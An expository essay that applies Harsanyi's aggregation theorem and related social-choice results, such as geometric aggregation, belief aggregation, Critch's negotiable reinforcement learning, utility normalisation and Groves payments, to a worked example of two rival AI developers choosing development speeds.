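Harsanyi believed that his theorem gave utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, the foundation it lacked. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark objected that the theorem adds up something other than well-being. Suppose someone prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Their utility must then rise more between $0 and $500 than between $500 and $1,000. As Mongin and Pivato explain, this difference reflects only the person's attitude to risk, so it doesn't show that the first $500 does more for their well-being.

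The difference can change the ranking. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare two people who each have 5 units of well-being with two who have 10 and 0. Total well-being is 10 in both cases, but if utility is the square root of well-being, total utility is about 4.5 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Adding up utilities then gives priority to the worse off, which is a rival view to utilitarianism.

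In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to any one precise quantity, so he was free to define it using choices between lotteries. Similarly, calling one box "twice the size" of another could mean that it has twice the side length or twice the volume, until someone chooses a measure.

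For AI developers, what the doctrine is called hardly matters, since a company can be party to a treaty without having well-being. But the objection still matters in practice, because adding up utilities of this kind lets each company's appetite for risk affect how much it gets, and a planner would need a reason to allow that.

### Ten cakes

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that a weighted sum is too rigid a goal for a group to adopt. In his example, Alice and Bob each have a utility that is linear in cake, so a tenth cake is worth as much to them as the first. Suppose they have ten cakes to share, Alice's weight is 1 and Bob's is ρ. The table shows how many cakes each gets with these utilities, and how many each would get if utility were the logarithm of the number of cakes.

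| ρ | Linear utilities (Alice, Bob) | Logarithmic utilities (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 0 | 6.67, 3.33 |
| 0.99 | 10, 0 | 5.03, 4.97 |
| 1 | Any split | 5, 5 |
| 1.01 | 0, 10 | 4.98, 5.02 |

With linear utilities, a tiny change in the weights can move every cake from Alice to Bob. At ρ = 1 the merged agent is indifferent about who gets the cakes, so the smallest outside incentive could decide the outcome. Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but the loser would have a strong motive to back out. Both also have a motive to lie about their utilities, because maximising the weighted sum gives more cake to whoever seems to gain more from it. Ngo thinks groups should instead agree on decision procedures that each member does best by following, such as having one person cut a cake and the other choose a piece.

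The right-hand column shows how much of this depends on linearity. With diminishing returns, small changes in the weights have small effects. The two developers face diminishing returns, so their speeds change smoothly with ρ.

A prior agreement on shares also helps. Suppose Alice and Bob first agree to split everything equally, then choose between a recipe that makes 10 cakes and one that makes 12. The weighted sum is 5 + 5ρ for the first recipe and 6 + 6ρ for the second, so the second is larger for every positive ρ. The weights no longer determine who gets the cake, but Alice and Bob have to negotiate the shares some other way, and they can only agree in advance on how to divide what they foresee.

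Fixed shares can also be wasteful. Suppose it is equally likely that the available flour would make 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob, and that it would make 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob. Splitting the flour equally gives one of them 6 cakes and the other 5, so each expects 5.5. A group with equal weights gives all the flour to whoever can get 12 cakes from it, so each expects 6. If their utilities are linear, both prefer this deal before they know which case holds. Anyone who finds it unacceptable either doesn't have linear utility or doesn't trust the other to honour the deal.

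### Gains left on the table

The strongest reason to accept a weighted sum is that other policies miss opportunities to make everyone better off. Suppose the developers adopt a proposal only if neither objects. One proposal gives Developer 1 a gain of 3 and Developer 2 a loss of 1, and another does the reverse. Each developer vetoes one, although the two together would leave both better off by 2. A group maximising u1 + ρu2 accepts both if ρ is between one third and 3, and at least one otherwise.

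*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* makes a similar point with peppers and mushrooms. A system that refuses to give up a mushroom for a pepper should be willing to give up a pepper for two mushrooms, because the two trades together would gain it a mushroom. A market of people with different tastes can refuse both trades.

The weighted-sum theorem from the earlier section extends this to any group that can use lotteries. If such a group's policy does not maximise any weighted sum, another policy would help at least one member without harming anyone.

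Ngo accepts this but doubts that a group can always reach an efficient policy safely. Perfectly consistent decisions may require a single decision-maker, who would have little reason to keep serving the other members. Countries put up with some inefficiency from democratic competition because they don't trust anyone with that much power. This is a serious consideration for rival AI developers, because a veto protects its holder if the other side cheats, even though it wastes some gains.

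### Multiplying instead of adding

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, favours geometric aggregation, in which a group maximises the product of its members' expected utilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight. If Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes and have equal weights and linear utilities, the product is a(10 − a), where a is the number of cakes Alice gets. This is highest when each gets 5. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets two thirds of the cakes. The group doesn't need a prior agreement on shares, and changing the units of anyone's utility doesn't affect the division.

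Maximising the product violates the independence axiom. With equal weights, licensing either developer gives a product of 10 × 0 = 0, the joint project gives 16, and a coin toss for the licence gives 5 × 5 = 25. The group therefore ranks the toss above both of its possible results. Garrabrant considers the axiom unjustified, because rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness through prior agreements, or even hypothetical ones.

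When all utilities are positive, geometric aggregation need not waste anything in a single decision, because the product rises whenever one member gains and nobody loses. But no fixed set of weights can reproduce its choices across different decisions. If each cake that Alice gave up became two cakes for Bob, the group would choose 5 for Alice and 10 for Bob. A weighted sum allows that choice only if ρ = 1/2, whereas the original 5–5 split required ρ = 1.

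A group that maximises the product of its members' expected utilities may later want to abandon its own plan. Epstein and Segal illustrate this with two people who share one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. The product is highest if they toss a coin for the health and take one unit of money each, for an expected utility of 7 each. After the toss, this plan gives the winner 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving the loser both units of money would leave the winner with 10 and the loser with 3, a product of 30, so the group breaks its promise to give the winner one unit.

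The group can avoid this by also counting what each member would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. If the group adds these amounts before multiplying, the original plan scores 14 × 14 = 196 and the alternative 12 × 15 = 180, so it keeps to the plan. A treaty between governments would also have to count outcomes that didn't happen, and a new government might not feel bound by its predecessor's coin toss.

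Geometric aggregation also needs a meaningful zero for each utility. Developer 2 has a utility of −14.5 at the unregulated equilibrium, and multiplying by a negative number would reward making the other developer worse off. Measuring each actor's gain over what it would get without a deal solves this, and with equal weights the result is the Nash bargaining solution.

### Companies and states as rational actors

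Hänni includes the European Union and individual countries among the groups to which Harsanyi's theorem might apply, but warns that it is often unclear how or whether it does. The first premise requires each company or state to have stable preferences between lotteries, yet each is itself a group. By Harsanyi's argument, a company can satisfy the axioms and respect unanimity among its owners and staff only if it maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. A boardroom dispute or an election can change those weights. Ngo suggests that companies can merge more easily because they aim to maximise shareholder value, which comes fairly close to having an explicit utility function. For a similar reason, he expects dictatorships to join a coalition more easily than democracies do.

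For the second premise to hold, the group would need a body that ranked risky policies consistently for years. The group's membership would also have to stay fixed, because if each company had a weight of 1, Developer 1 could double its owners' influence by splitting into two companies.

The unanimity premise is more plausible when each actor cares only about its own welfare, and Hänni would restrict it to such cases. That restriction would exclude a government that wants its rival to fall behind, or a company whose founders want to protect the whole world. The premise is also hard to defend when the actors disagree about probabilities, as AI developers do about the risk of catastrophe. Mongin and Pivato show that if two actors differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, Harsanyi's premises generally contradict one another.

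## Weights when actors disagree about the risks

Harsanyi's argument assumes that the actors and the group all rank the same lotteries and agree on the probabilities in them. That is reasonable for a coin toss, but nobody can look up the chance that a new AI system causes a disaster, or that one company overtakes another, so each actor has to rely on its own estimate. Actors then differ in their beliefs as well as their utilities, and a group that wants to maximise expected utility has to choose its own probabilities as well as a set of weights.

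### Two rivals who both prefer to race

Suppose two rivals can either race for a prize worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, or sign an agreement worth 6 to each. The agreement is worth more in total because racing is wasteful. But each rival thinks it would win with probability 0.8, so it expects 8 from racing and prefers that to the agreement.

The two rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 1.6, so they can't both be right. If the first rival's true chance is p, racing is worth 10p to it and 10(1 − p) to the other, for a total of 10. At least one rival can therefore expect no more than 5 from racing and would be better off with the agreement. If p is between 0.4 and 0.6, both would be better off with it.

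Both members prefer the race, so Harsanyi's unanimity premise still requires the group to prefer it. But a group that weights the rivals equally will prefer the agreement whatever probability it adopts, because the race is worth 10 in total and the agreement 12.

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gave the name "spurious unanimity" to this kind of agreement, in which people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident. Mongin's own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep it and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everybody wants the bridge,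 but Mongin argues that this gives an outside funder no reason to build it, because the funder would have to accept contradictory reasons.

### Why no group belief works

Unequal weights don't solve the problem if everyone has some weight. To see why, suppose Developer 1 puts the probability of a serious warning incident next year at 0.2 and Developer 2 puts it at 0.8. As in the previous section, each can receive a tax break that doesn't affect the other.

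Developer 1 thinks the incident has a probability of 0.2, so it is indifferent between a large tax break if the incident happens and a certain, smaller one worth 20 percent as much to it. Developer 2 is unaffected by the choice, so the group must be indifferent too. If Developer 1 has any weight, the group's probability for the incident must then be 0.2. Developer 2 thinks the probability is 0.8, so by the same reasoning, if Developer 2 has any weight, the group's probability must be 0.8. The group can't hold both probabilities, so one developer must have a weight of zero.

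In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved an early version of this result. They assumed that the group forms its beliefs only from the members' beliefs and its values only from their values, that it adopts any belief all members share, and that its choices are always Pareto-efficient. The group's beliefs must then be those of one member. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) found that a weak unanimity condition leads to a dictator. He also found that no solution exists under a stronger condition, like Harsanyi's, that gives every member some influence.

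Exceptions arise when the members' utilities are not independent. If both developers had the same utility function, for example, the group could adopt it and average their beliefs without ever overruling a preference they shared. Actors who want the same thing can therefore disagree about risk and still satisfy Harsanyi's premises.

Even when actors hold ranges of probabilities rather than single estimates, it may be impossible to give all of them positive weight. Suppose one actor puts the risk of a catastrophe between 1 and 10 percent, and another between 5 and 50 percent. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, describe an earlier theorem under which both can have positive weight because the ranges overlap. But actors usually find some numbers in their range more plausible than others. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect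 all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that they can then all have positive weight only if they share a most plausible estimate. If their most plausible estimates differ even slightly, at least one actor gets no weight.

Even when actors have identical ranges of probabilities, problems can arise if the group also has to respect their shared doubts. Kurata and Nakamura imagine two politicians, Ann and Bob, considering a reform. Ann gains 30 in one state of the world and loses 70 in the other, and Bob the reverse. Both think the probability of the first state could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because Ann would gain 10 on average if the probability were 0.8, and so would Bob if it were 0.2. If the group has to share their doubt, it can't say that the status quo is at least as good either, even though the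 reform gives the two of them a combined loss of 40 in either state.

### Respecting only some agreements

The most influential remedy is to weaken the unanimity premise. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, require the group to follow its members' unanimous preference only when they also agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. They prove that the group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. Guaranteeing that all the weights are positive requires further conditions. The two sets of weights can differ, so a group could give the most weight to its best forecaster's beliefs about the risks and still count everyone's interests equally.

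With equal weights of both kinds, the group gives each of the two rivals a 0.5 chance of winning, values the race at 5 for each, and so chooses the agreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a related test, which counts unanimity only if some single belief could justify everyone's preference. Racing fails this test too, because the first rival should race only if p, its chance of winning, is above 0.6, and the second only if p is below 0.4.

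One objection to averaging beliefs is that people can agree on a probability only because each lacks what the other knows. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance. In an example of Mongin's, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, 10 percent of the balls are white, and put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls in total. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10 percent, because the other ball would have to be white too. If both say 10 percent, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even, but the average of their beliefs is still 10 percent.

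AI developers could easily be in this position. If two flaws are dangerous only together, and each developer has privately found one of them, both may honestly report a low risk. Mongin points out that in the urn example the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers, since each can then work out what the other saw. It would therefore make sense for developers to share their estimates, and preferably their evidence, before anyone averages the estimates.

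Arithmetic averaging also gives different results depending on whether it is done before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose two developers put the probability of a hidden flaw at 50 and 20 percent, and then see a test result that is four times as likely if the flaw exists. Their estimates rise to 80 and 50 percent, which average 65. But if they had averaged first, their shared estimate would have risen from 35 percent to about 68. Pivato and Tchouante note that geometric averages avoid this discrepancy. They see a deeper problem in using one theorem to settle both how much each actor's interests should count, which is an ethical question, and how likely an accident is, which isn't. They prove versions of Harsanyi's result that leave the group's beliefs open, so a planner could take its probabilities from another source, such as an expert panel.

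All of this is advice for an outside planner. Each rival still expects to win, and neither has a reason to sign an agreement just because the average of their beliefs favours it.

### Weights that follow predictions

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties, such as companies or states, that jointly build a machine to act for both of them, and it starts from the parties' own beliefs. The same mathematics applies to a pact between developers that specifies what they will do after each possible event.

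Call a pact efficient if it is Pareto-efficient when each developer judges it by its own probabilities. Pacts can include lotteries, so the weighted-sum theorem applies, and an efficient pact maximises

w1·E1[u1] + w2·E2[u2]

for some weights w1 and w2. Here E1 is an average that uses Developer 1's probabilities, and E2 one that uses Developer 2's. Each average can be split up by what might happen. If P1(o) and P2(o) are the probabilities that the developers give to an event o, that event contributes

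w1·P1(o)·E1[u1 given o] + w2·P2(o)·E2[u2 given o]

What the pact prescribes after o affects only this part of the total, so an efficient pact must make this part as large as possible. It therefore still maximises a weighted sum after o, but the weights are now w1·P1(o) and w2·P2(o). If we rescale them to add up to 1, Developer 1's new weight is

w1·P1(o) / (w1·P1(o) + w2·P2(o))

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Influence moves towards the developer who predicted events better, although nobody set out to reward good forecasting. If the developers had the same beliefs, as Harsanyi assumed, P1(o) and P2(o) would cancel out and the weights would never change.

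Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each, and the developers' probabilities for the warning incident are 0.2 and 0.8 as before. If the incident happens, the products are 0.1 and 0.4, so the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8. If it doesn't, the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If the first incident happens and so does a second, to which the developers again gave probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Developer 1's weight falls to about 0.06.

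The effect on the developers' speeds is large. The table assumes that the pact sets the speeds once it is clear whether the incident has happened, and that the incident doesn't change either utility function.

| | ρ | Speeds | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 4 | (0, 4.75) | −4.8 | 12.5 |
| No incident | 1/4 | (8.25, 1) | 39.2 | −20.3 |

By their own estimates, Developer 1 expects 30.4 from this pact and Developer 2 expects 5.9. With fixed equal weights, they would expect 32 and −6. If ρ started at 1/2 instead of 1, they would expect 35.9 and −2.5, so both would prefer the shifting weights to fixed equal weights or no pact.

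In effect, the developers are betting against each other. Critch and Russell (2017) illustrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects 27, instead of the 20 from an equal split. No fixed weights can produce this arrangement, because the colour doesn't change how much either of them values cake.

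A bet could replace the race between the two rivals. Suppose they could divide the 12 from their agreement however they liked, and a cheap test could show who would have won the race. If they gave the whole 12 to the winner of the test, each would expect 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, more than the 8 from racing. Racing is therefore inefficient even by the rivals' own overconfident estimates, provided that such a test exists and both trust it.

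But the gains from a bet are partly imaginary, because the rivals expect a combined 19.2 from a total of 12. The no-betting test excludes this kind of unanimity, and a neutral planner has no reason to count it either. Critch's result is more useful for finding a pact that both sides would sign than for judging which pact is best. Like Harsanyi's theorem, it does not determine the starting weights.

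### Would the loser stay?

Once the bet is settled, the side that lost would do better by leaving the pact. If there is an incident, Developer 1 has to stop completely and gets −4.8, although it would get 35.5 if the pact collapsed and both returned to (9, 5). If there is no incident, Developer 2 gets −20.3, compared with −14.5 without a pact. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem and say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them afterwards.

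If nobody can enforce the pact, ρ has to stay between about 0.38 and 0.61, the range in which both developers do better than at (9, 5). The highest value in that range is about 1.6 times the lowest, whereas Critch's rule would make ρ sixteen times as high after an incident as after none. Developers who can leave the pact could therefore make only a small part of that shift.

A machine that both sides had irrevocably put in charge could carry out the whole agreement. But Critch and Russell note that the parties usually continue to exist and can interfere. For example, a government that had just lost most of its influence over a shared AI system might still have the data centre on its territory.

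An incident may also persuade Developer 1 that AI is more dangerous than it had thought. It might then agree to slow down without any change in the weights. So a pact that slows both developers after an incident would probably be easier to keep than one that transfers control from one developer to the other.

Bets on incidents also give Developer 1 a reason to hide incidents, since it would lose influence if one came to light, and give Developer 2 a reason to call every malfunction an incident. Critch adds that the parties may misreport their beliefs or exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. The result also assumes that each side knows what the other believes and still disagrees. Developers know things about their own systems that outsiders don't, so if one is eager to bet that its system is safe, the other should treat that as evidence and may want to revise its estimate before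 signing.

Disagreement about an outright catastrophe is the hardest case, because the side that predicted it may not be able to use the weight it gains. Suppose one party thinks that AI has a 10 percent chance each year of causing human extinction, and the other thinks 1 percent. Each year of survival multiplies the optimist's weight relative to the pessimist's by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. If they start with equal weights, the pessimist's share falls to about 28 percent after ten years. The pessimist's weight rises only if extinction occurs, when nobody is left to benefit. A pessimist should therefore ask for benefits in advance, for example slower development now in return for less influence later if nothing has gone wrong.

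## Setting weights by comparing utilities across actors

Suppose the two developers agree about the risks and agree to count their interests equally. They still can't tell which speeds to choose, because the speeds depend on the units used for each developer's utility. In the units used so far, equal weights give speeds of (6, 4) and utilities of (32, −6). Developer 1 loses by this agreement, since it would get 35.5 without one. If we measure Developer 1's utility in units a third as large, a planner who uses equal weights maximises 3u1 + u2, with u1 and u2 still in the original units. In those original units, ρ is 1/3, the speeds are (8, 2) and the utilities are (38, −16), so Developer 2 would do better with the −14.5 it gets without an agreement.

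Both planners can truthfully say they treated the developers equally. To choose between the planners, someone has to decide how much of Developer 1's utility is worth one unit of Developer 2's.

### Choosing a yardstick

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a change in the world that can serve as a common unit. Anyone must be able to describe the change without mentioning preferences, and it must raise a given actor's utility by the same amount wherever that actor starts. An extra dollar qualifies if utility is linear in money. A fixed shift of probability from a bad outcome to a good one qualifies if actors maximise expected utility.

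If the yardstick is worth k1 to Developer 1 and k2 to Developer 2, the planner divides each utility by that amount and maximises

u1/k1 + u2/k2

so ρ = k1/k2. Suppose a one-point cut in the chance of a major accident is worth 2 to Developer 1 and 4 to Developer 2. Then ρ is 1/2 and the speeds are (7.5, 3). If the yardstick is instead a billion dollars, worth 1/3 to Developer 1 and 1 to Developer 2, then ρ is 1/3 and the speeds are (8, 2). An actor who values the yardstick more gets a smaller weight. Measuring everything in units of safety therefore costs influence to whoever cares most about safety, which is probably not what someone who proposed it would have in mind.

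Caradonna and Raines show that several yardsticks can be equally valid but lead to different decisions, and that preferences alone don't determine which to use. For expected-utility maximisers with sufficiently varied preferences, the valid yardsticks lead to a weighted sum of utilities, a product of utilities measured from some zero point, or a mixture of the two.

### Equal range

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, set each actor's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1, then add:

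W = Σ (u_i − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i)

Under this rule, moving one percentage point of probability from an actor's worst outcome to its best counts the same for every actor. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the rule from three conditions on the rate at which a planner trades one actor's chances against another's. First, the rate between two actors must depend only on those two actors' preferences. Second, it must not change when actors revise their views of options that they all regard as equivalent to lotteries over the remaining options. Third, the planner must treat all actors alike.

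The rule removes the arbitrary unit, since tripling u1 also triples its range. But it makes the weights depend on which options are listed. The last column below gives the speeds a planner would choose with the resulting ρ.

| Speeds on the list | Range of u1 | Range of u2 | ρ | Chosen speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 7 for Developer 1, 5 or 3 for Developer 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | (7.5, 3) |
| Anything up to 9 and 5 | 45.5 | 39.5 | 1.15 | (5.5, 4.1) |
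| Anything up to 18 and 5 | 45.5 | 66.5 | 0.68 | (6.9, 3.5) |

Developer 1 would never run at a speed of 18, because both developers would do worse than if it ran at 9. Yet including such speeds as options widens Developer 2's range of utilities, which lowers its weight and lets Developer 1 go faster. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Kenneth Arrow with noticing in 1951 that adding or removing options nobody wants can change the result.

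Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, compare two ways to draw up the list. One includes only options that are currently feasible, and the other includes everything possible in the setting. The short list can give very bad results. With two options, each actor's range is the gap between them, so every actor who prefers one option counts the same and the rule becomes a majority vote. In an example they take from David Pearce, four children would each get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000 if a fifth child died. If the list has only those two options, the rule chooses the death by four to one. If the list also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for almost nothing and the rule chooses to let the fifth child live.

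For AI, though, the long list would presumably include catastrophe. Suppose Developer 1 puts a catastrophe at −100 and Developer 2 puts it at −1,000. Adding catastrophe to the list of speeds up to 9 and 5 lowers ρ to about 0.14, and the planner stops Developer 2 while Developer 1 runs at about 8.6. Developer 2, which fears catastrophe more, loses nearly all its influence over everything else. Peitler and Schlag would use the short list for bargaining and the long one for policy, and they warn that a planner free to tailor the list could justify almost any choice.

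### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, object that the equal-range rule uses only the best and worst outcomes. They mostly discuss a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, a problem with the same mathematics. In one example, Sophie is 99 percent confident in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives 1 percent to a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Equal ranges make the lie as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first. She would therefore have to tell the truth even if her confidence in the second theory were only one in a hundred million.

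Their alternative is to divide each utility by its standard deviation across the options. They want to give actors "equal say", and offer two arguments that this rule does so. The first treats each utility function as a point with one coordinate per option and measures its distance from complete indifference. If this is ordinary straight-line distance, equal distances mean equal variances. Under the second, which draws on the theory of voting power, a tiny increase in any actor's weight should improve the expected decision by the same amount on that actor's normalised scale. Neither argument is conclusive. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, including equal range, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues endorse equal variance only tentatively.

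With the four fast and slow pairs, the developers' standard deviations are 1.41 and 3.16, so ρ is 0.45 and the speeds are (7.7, 2.8). If all speeds up to 9 and 5 are equally likely, ρ is 1.41 and the speeds are (4.8, 4.3). So this rule also depends on the list and, unlike equal range, has the weakness of counting duplicates. Suppose the list has ten versions each of (9, 5) and (7, 3), differing only in the city where the developers sign the treaty. Developer 1 is indifferent between these two pairs and Developer 2 isn't, so the copies reduce the spread of u1 more than that of u2, and ρ falls from 0.45 to 0.27.

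Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would weight options by the probability, before any evidence, that the decision-maker would face them, and average over all possible decisions. Rival governments have no agreed probabilities of this kind. Normalising separately for each decision is easier, but the planner's choices can then form a cycle. With three developers and two options at a time, equal-variance normalisation gives the same result as a majority vote. If the developers' rankings are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the planner would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

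Designers of AI systems already make these choices, sometimes in passing. Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, scale every stakeholder's rewards to between 0 and 1 and say that this is "without loss of generality". That is wrong if the system then adds up the rewards, because the scaling fixes the weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) is more open about the choice. It averages the importance that stakeholders attach to various criteria, after scaling each person's numbers so that their squares add up to 1, and mentions scaling the numbers themselves to add up to 1 as an alternative. If one person cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting time, the first scaling makes survival 2.4 times as important as waiting time, and the second makes it 3 times as important.

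### Money

Economists most often compare utilities in money. They divide each actor's utility by the utility it gets from an extra dollar, then sum the results, which amounts to adding up what everyone would pay. The defence of this method is that if the total rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. With the billion-dollar yardstick above, moving from (9, 5) to (8, 2) is worth $7.5 billion to Developer 1 and costs Developer 2 $1.5 billion. Any payment from Developer 1 to Developer 2 between those amounts leaves both better off. Without a payment, Developer 2 loses and the defence no longer applies. Dollar weights also favour the rich, as Negishi weights do in climate models.

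A less familiar problem is that the verdict can depend on which good the planner uses to measure value. Suppose, in an example adapted from a proof by Peitler and Schlag, that the developers cannot trade, and that an hour on a certain chip is worth $3 to Developer 1 and 50 cents to Developer 2. The planner can give Developer 1 an hour or give Developer 2 $2. Giving the hour is better if the planner measures value in dollars ($3 against $2), but giving the money is better if the planner measures it in chip hours, because $2 is worth four hours to Developer 2.

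Caradonna and Raines find that the usual money measures of utility can lack a common unit. In their example, a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods, and three households with different tastes bear the cost. The planner converts each household's utility into the income that would provide it at fixed reference prices, then adds up these incomes. This sum favours one tax, while a sum of utilities measured in a common unit favours the other.

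### Counting people

A planner could instead weight each actor by the number of people it affects or represents, on the principle that everybody counts once. Each group then contributes its population times the utility of a typical member.

Peitler and Schlag use the example of a seller who charges students $20 and adults $35 to show how much headcounts can matter. A law requiring one price would set it at $30. The students' total gain from buying would fall from $10,000 to $2,500 and the adults' would rise from $61,250 to $80,000, so the law passes a test that adds up dollar gains. On a scale where 1 is what each person would gain if the product were free, a typical student falls from 0.25 to 0.06 and a typical adult rises from 0.25 to 0.33. If the test adds up these scores instead, the law fails when the groups are equally large and passes only if fewer than about 29 percent of buyers are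 students.

The headcount works here because each person's utility already has a scale. If Developer 2 is a government acting for three times as many people as Developer 1, a planner might set ρ to 3, which would stop Developer 1 completely. But ρ would then multiply a utility whose unit is still arbitrary. For people, one proposal for setting the unit, which *Quantifying Inefficiency* attributes to Fleurbaey and Zuber, is to treat an extra dollar as equally valuable to everyone at the poverty line. Even with a common unit, a headcount treats someone who loses a career to AI like someone who gets slightly better search results, unless each person's scale also reflects how much that person stands to gain or lose.

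### Sums, the worst-off, and the rules between them

A weighted sum doesn't care how utility is distributed. The opposite extreme is maximin, which maximises the utility of whoever is worse off. Anthony Atkinson's work on income inequality in 1970 led to a family of rules that connects the two:

W = Σ u_i^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

ε measures aversion to inequality. When ε is 0, the rule is a sum of utilities. As ε approaches 1, the rule becomes a sum of logarithms, which ranks outcomes the same way as the product of utilities. As ε grows without limit, the rule approaches maximin. Utilities must be positive, so the two middle rules in the table use each developer's utility plus 30. The table shows the results on the original scale.

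| Rule | Speeds | u1 | u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (ε = 0) | (6, 4) | 32 | −6 |
| Product (ε = 1) | (3.9, 4.4) | 22.8 | 0.8 |
| ε = 2 | (2.9, 4.5) | 17.7 | 3.5 |
| Maximin | (1.5, 4.6) | 7.9 | 7.9 |

The sum requires comparing the developers' gains but not their levels, while maximin requires comparing their levels but not their gains. The rules in between work with ratios, so they generally require a common unit and a meaningful zero. The product needs only the zero, and moving it by adding 100 instead of 30 changes the product rule's speeds to (5.0, 4.2). *GTAlign* (2025), which trains language models to balance the user's welfare against the model's, uses the square root of the product so that completely neglecting either side gives a score of zero.

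There are good reasons to help people who are worse off, but it is much less clear that a company can be worse off than a government in any sense that calls for help. In this example, inequality aversion mostly penalises Developer 1 for having a higher utility number. Another way to protect actors is to maximise the sum subject to a limit on how much any actor may lose, as *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) does for AI systems that serve people with conflicting preferences. If neither developer may fall below what it gets without an agreement, the best speeds for an equally weighted sum are about (7.2, 3.3). This is the same as setting ρ to 0.61, so a limit on losses also changes the weights.

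### Exaggerated stakes

All these rules need information that the actors supply. If a planner adds up reported utilities, Developer 1 can triple its report and raise its true utility from 32 to 38. Developer 2 can do the same and raise its true utility from −6 to 12.4. If both triple their reports, they are back at (6, 4), and each has a reason to exaggerate further.

Normalising helps with this crude kind of lie. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives it as a reason for the practice, since no actor can then swamp the others by reporting huge numbers. An actor can still lie about how its options compare. Suppose the true utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, are these:

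| | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| License Developer 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Joint project | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| License Developer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The joint project wins, but if Developer 1 claims to value it at only 0.4, the project's sum drops to 1.0 and Developer 1 gets the licence. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post on the same normalisation rules, every efficient rule of this type without a dictator is vulnerable to lying. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) finds the same problem when several groups jointly fine-tune a language model and each reports what it wants. Without payments, a group can usually do better by misreporting.

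### Paying for the truth

The economist Theodore Groves found a system of payments that makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the developers' utilities are in billions of dollars. Each reports its utility function, and the planner chooses the speeds with the highest reported sum. The planner then pays Developer 1 whatever utility Developer 2 reported for those speeds, and charges it a fee that depends only on Developer 2's report. Developer 1 ends up with

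u1 + (Developer 2's reported utility) − fee

Developer 1 can't influence the fee, so it wants the speeds that maximise the first two terms. The planner will choose those speeds if Developer 1 reports truthfully, even if Developer 2 is lying. The same reasoning applies to Developer 2.

A common choice of fee for each developer is the highest utility the other developer could have got if the planner had ignored the one paying. Developer 1's fee is then 12.5, which is Developer 2's utility at (0, 5). Once the amount Developer 1 receives is subtracted from this fee, its net payment equals the loss it causes Developer 2.

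| Developer 1's report | Speeds | u1 | Net payment | u1 after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | (6, 4) | 32 | 18.5 | 13.5 |
| Tripled | (8, 2) | 38 | 28.5 | 9.5 |

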